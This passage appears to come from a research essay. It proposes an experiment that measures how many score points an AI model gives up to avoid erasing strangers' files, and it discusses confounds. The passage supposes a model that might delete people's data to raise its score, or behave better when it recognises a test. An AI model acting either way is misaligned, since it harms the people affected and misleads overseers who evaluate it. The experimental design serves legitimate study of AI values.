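A suitable experiment would require the model to give up something that matters to it. Suppose developers have trained a model to score highly on programming tasks, and the fastest solution to a new task would erase strangers' files. Saving the files would lower the score. The researchers would give no instruction about the files, and would vary the points lost and the number of people affected. The largest loss the model accepted to save the files would be its WTP in points. Comparing its WTP for 10 strangers and for 1,000 would be a scope test.

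The result would still be hard to interpret. A model might protect the files because it was trained not to delete other people's data, much as a survey respondent may pay out of duty without caring about whales. It might also recognise the test and behave better than it would elsewhere. The researchers would first have to show that the model pursues the score at all, since losing points is no sacrifice for a model that is indifferent to them.
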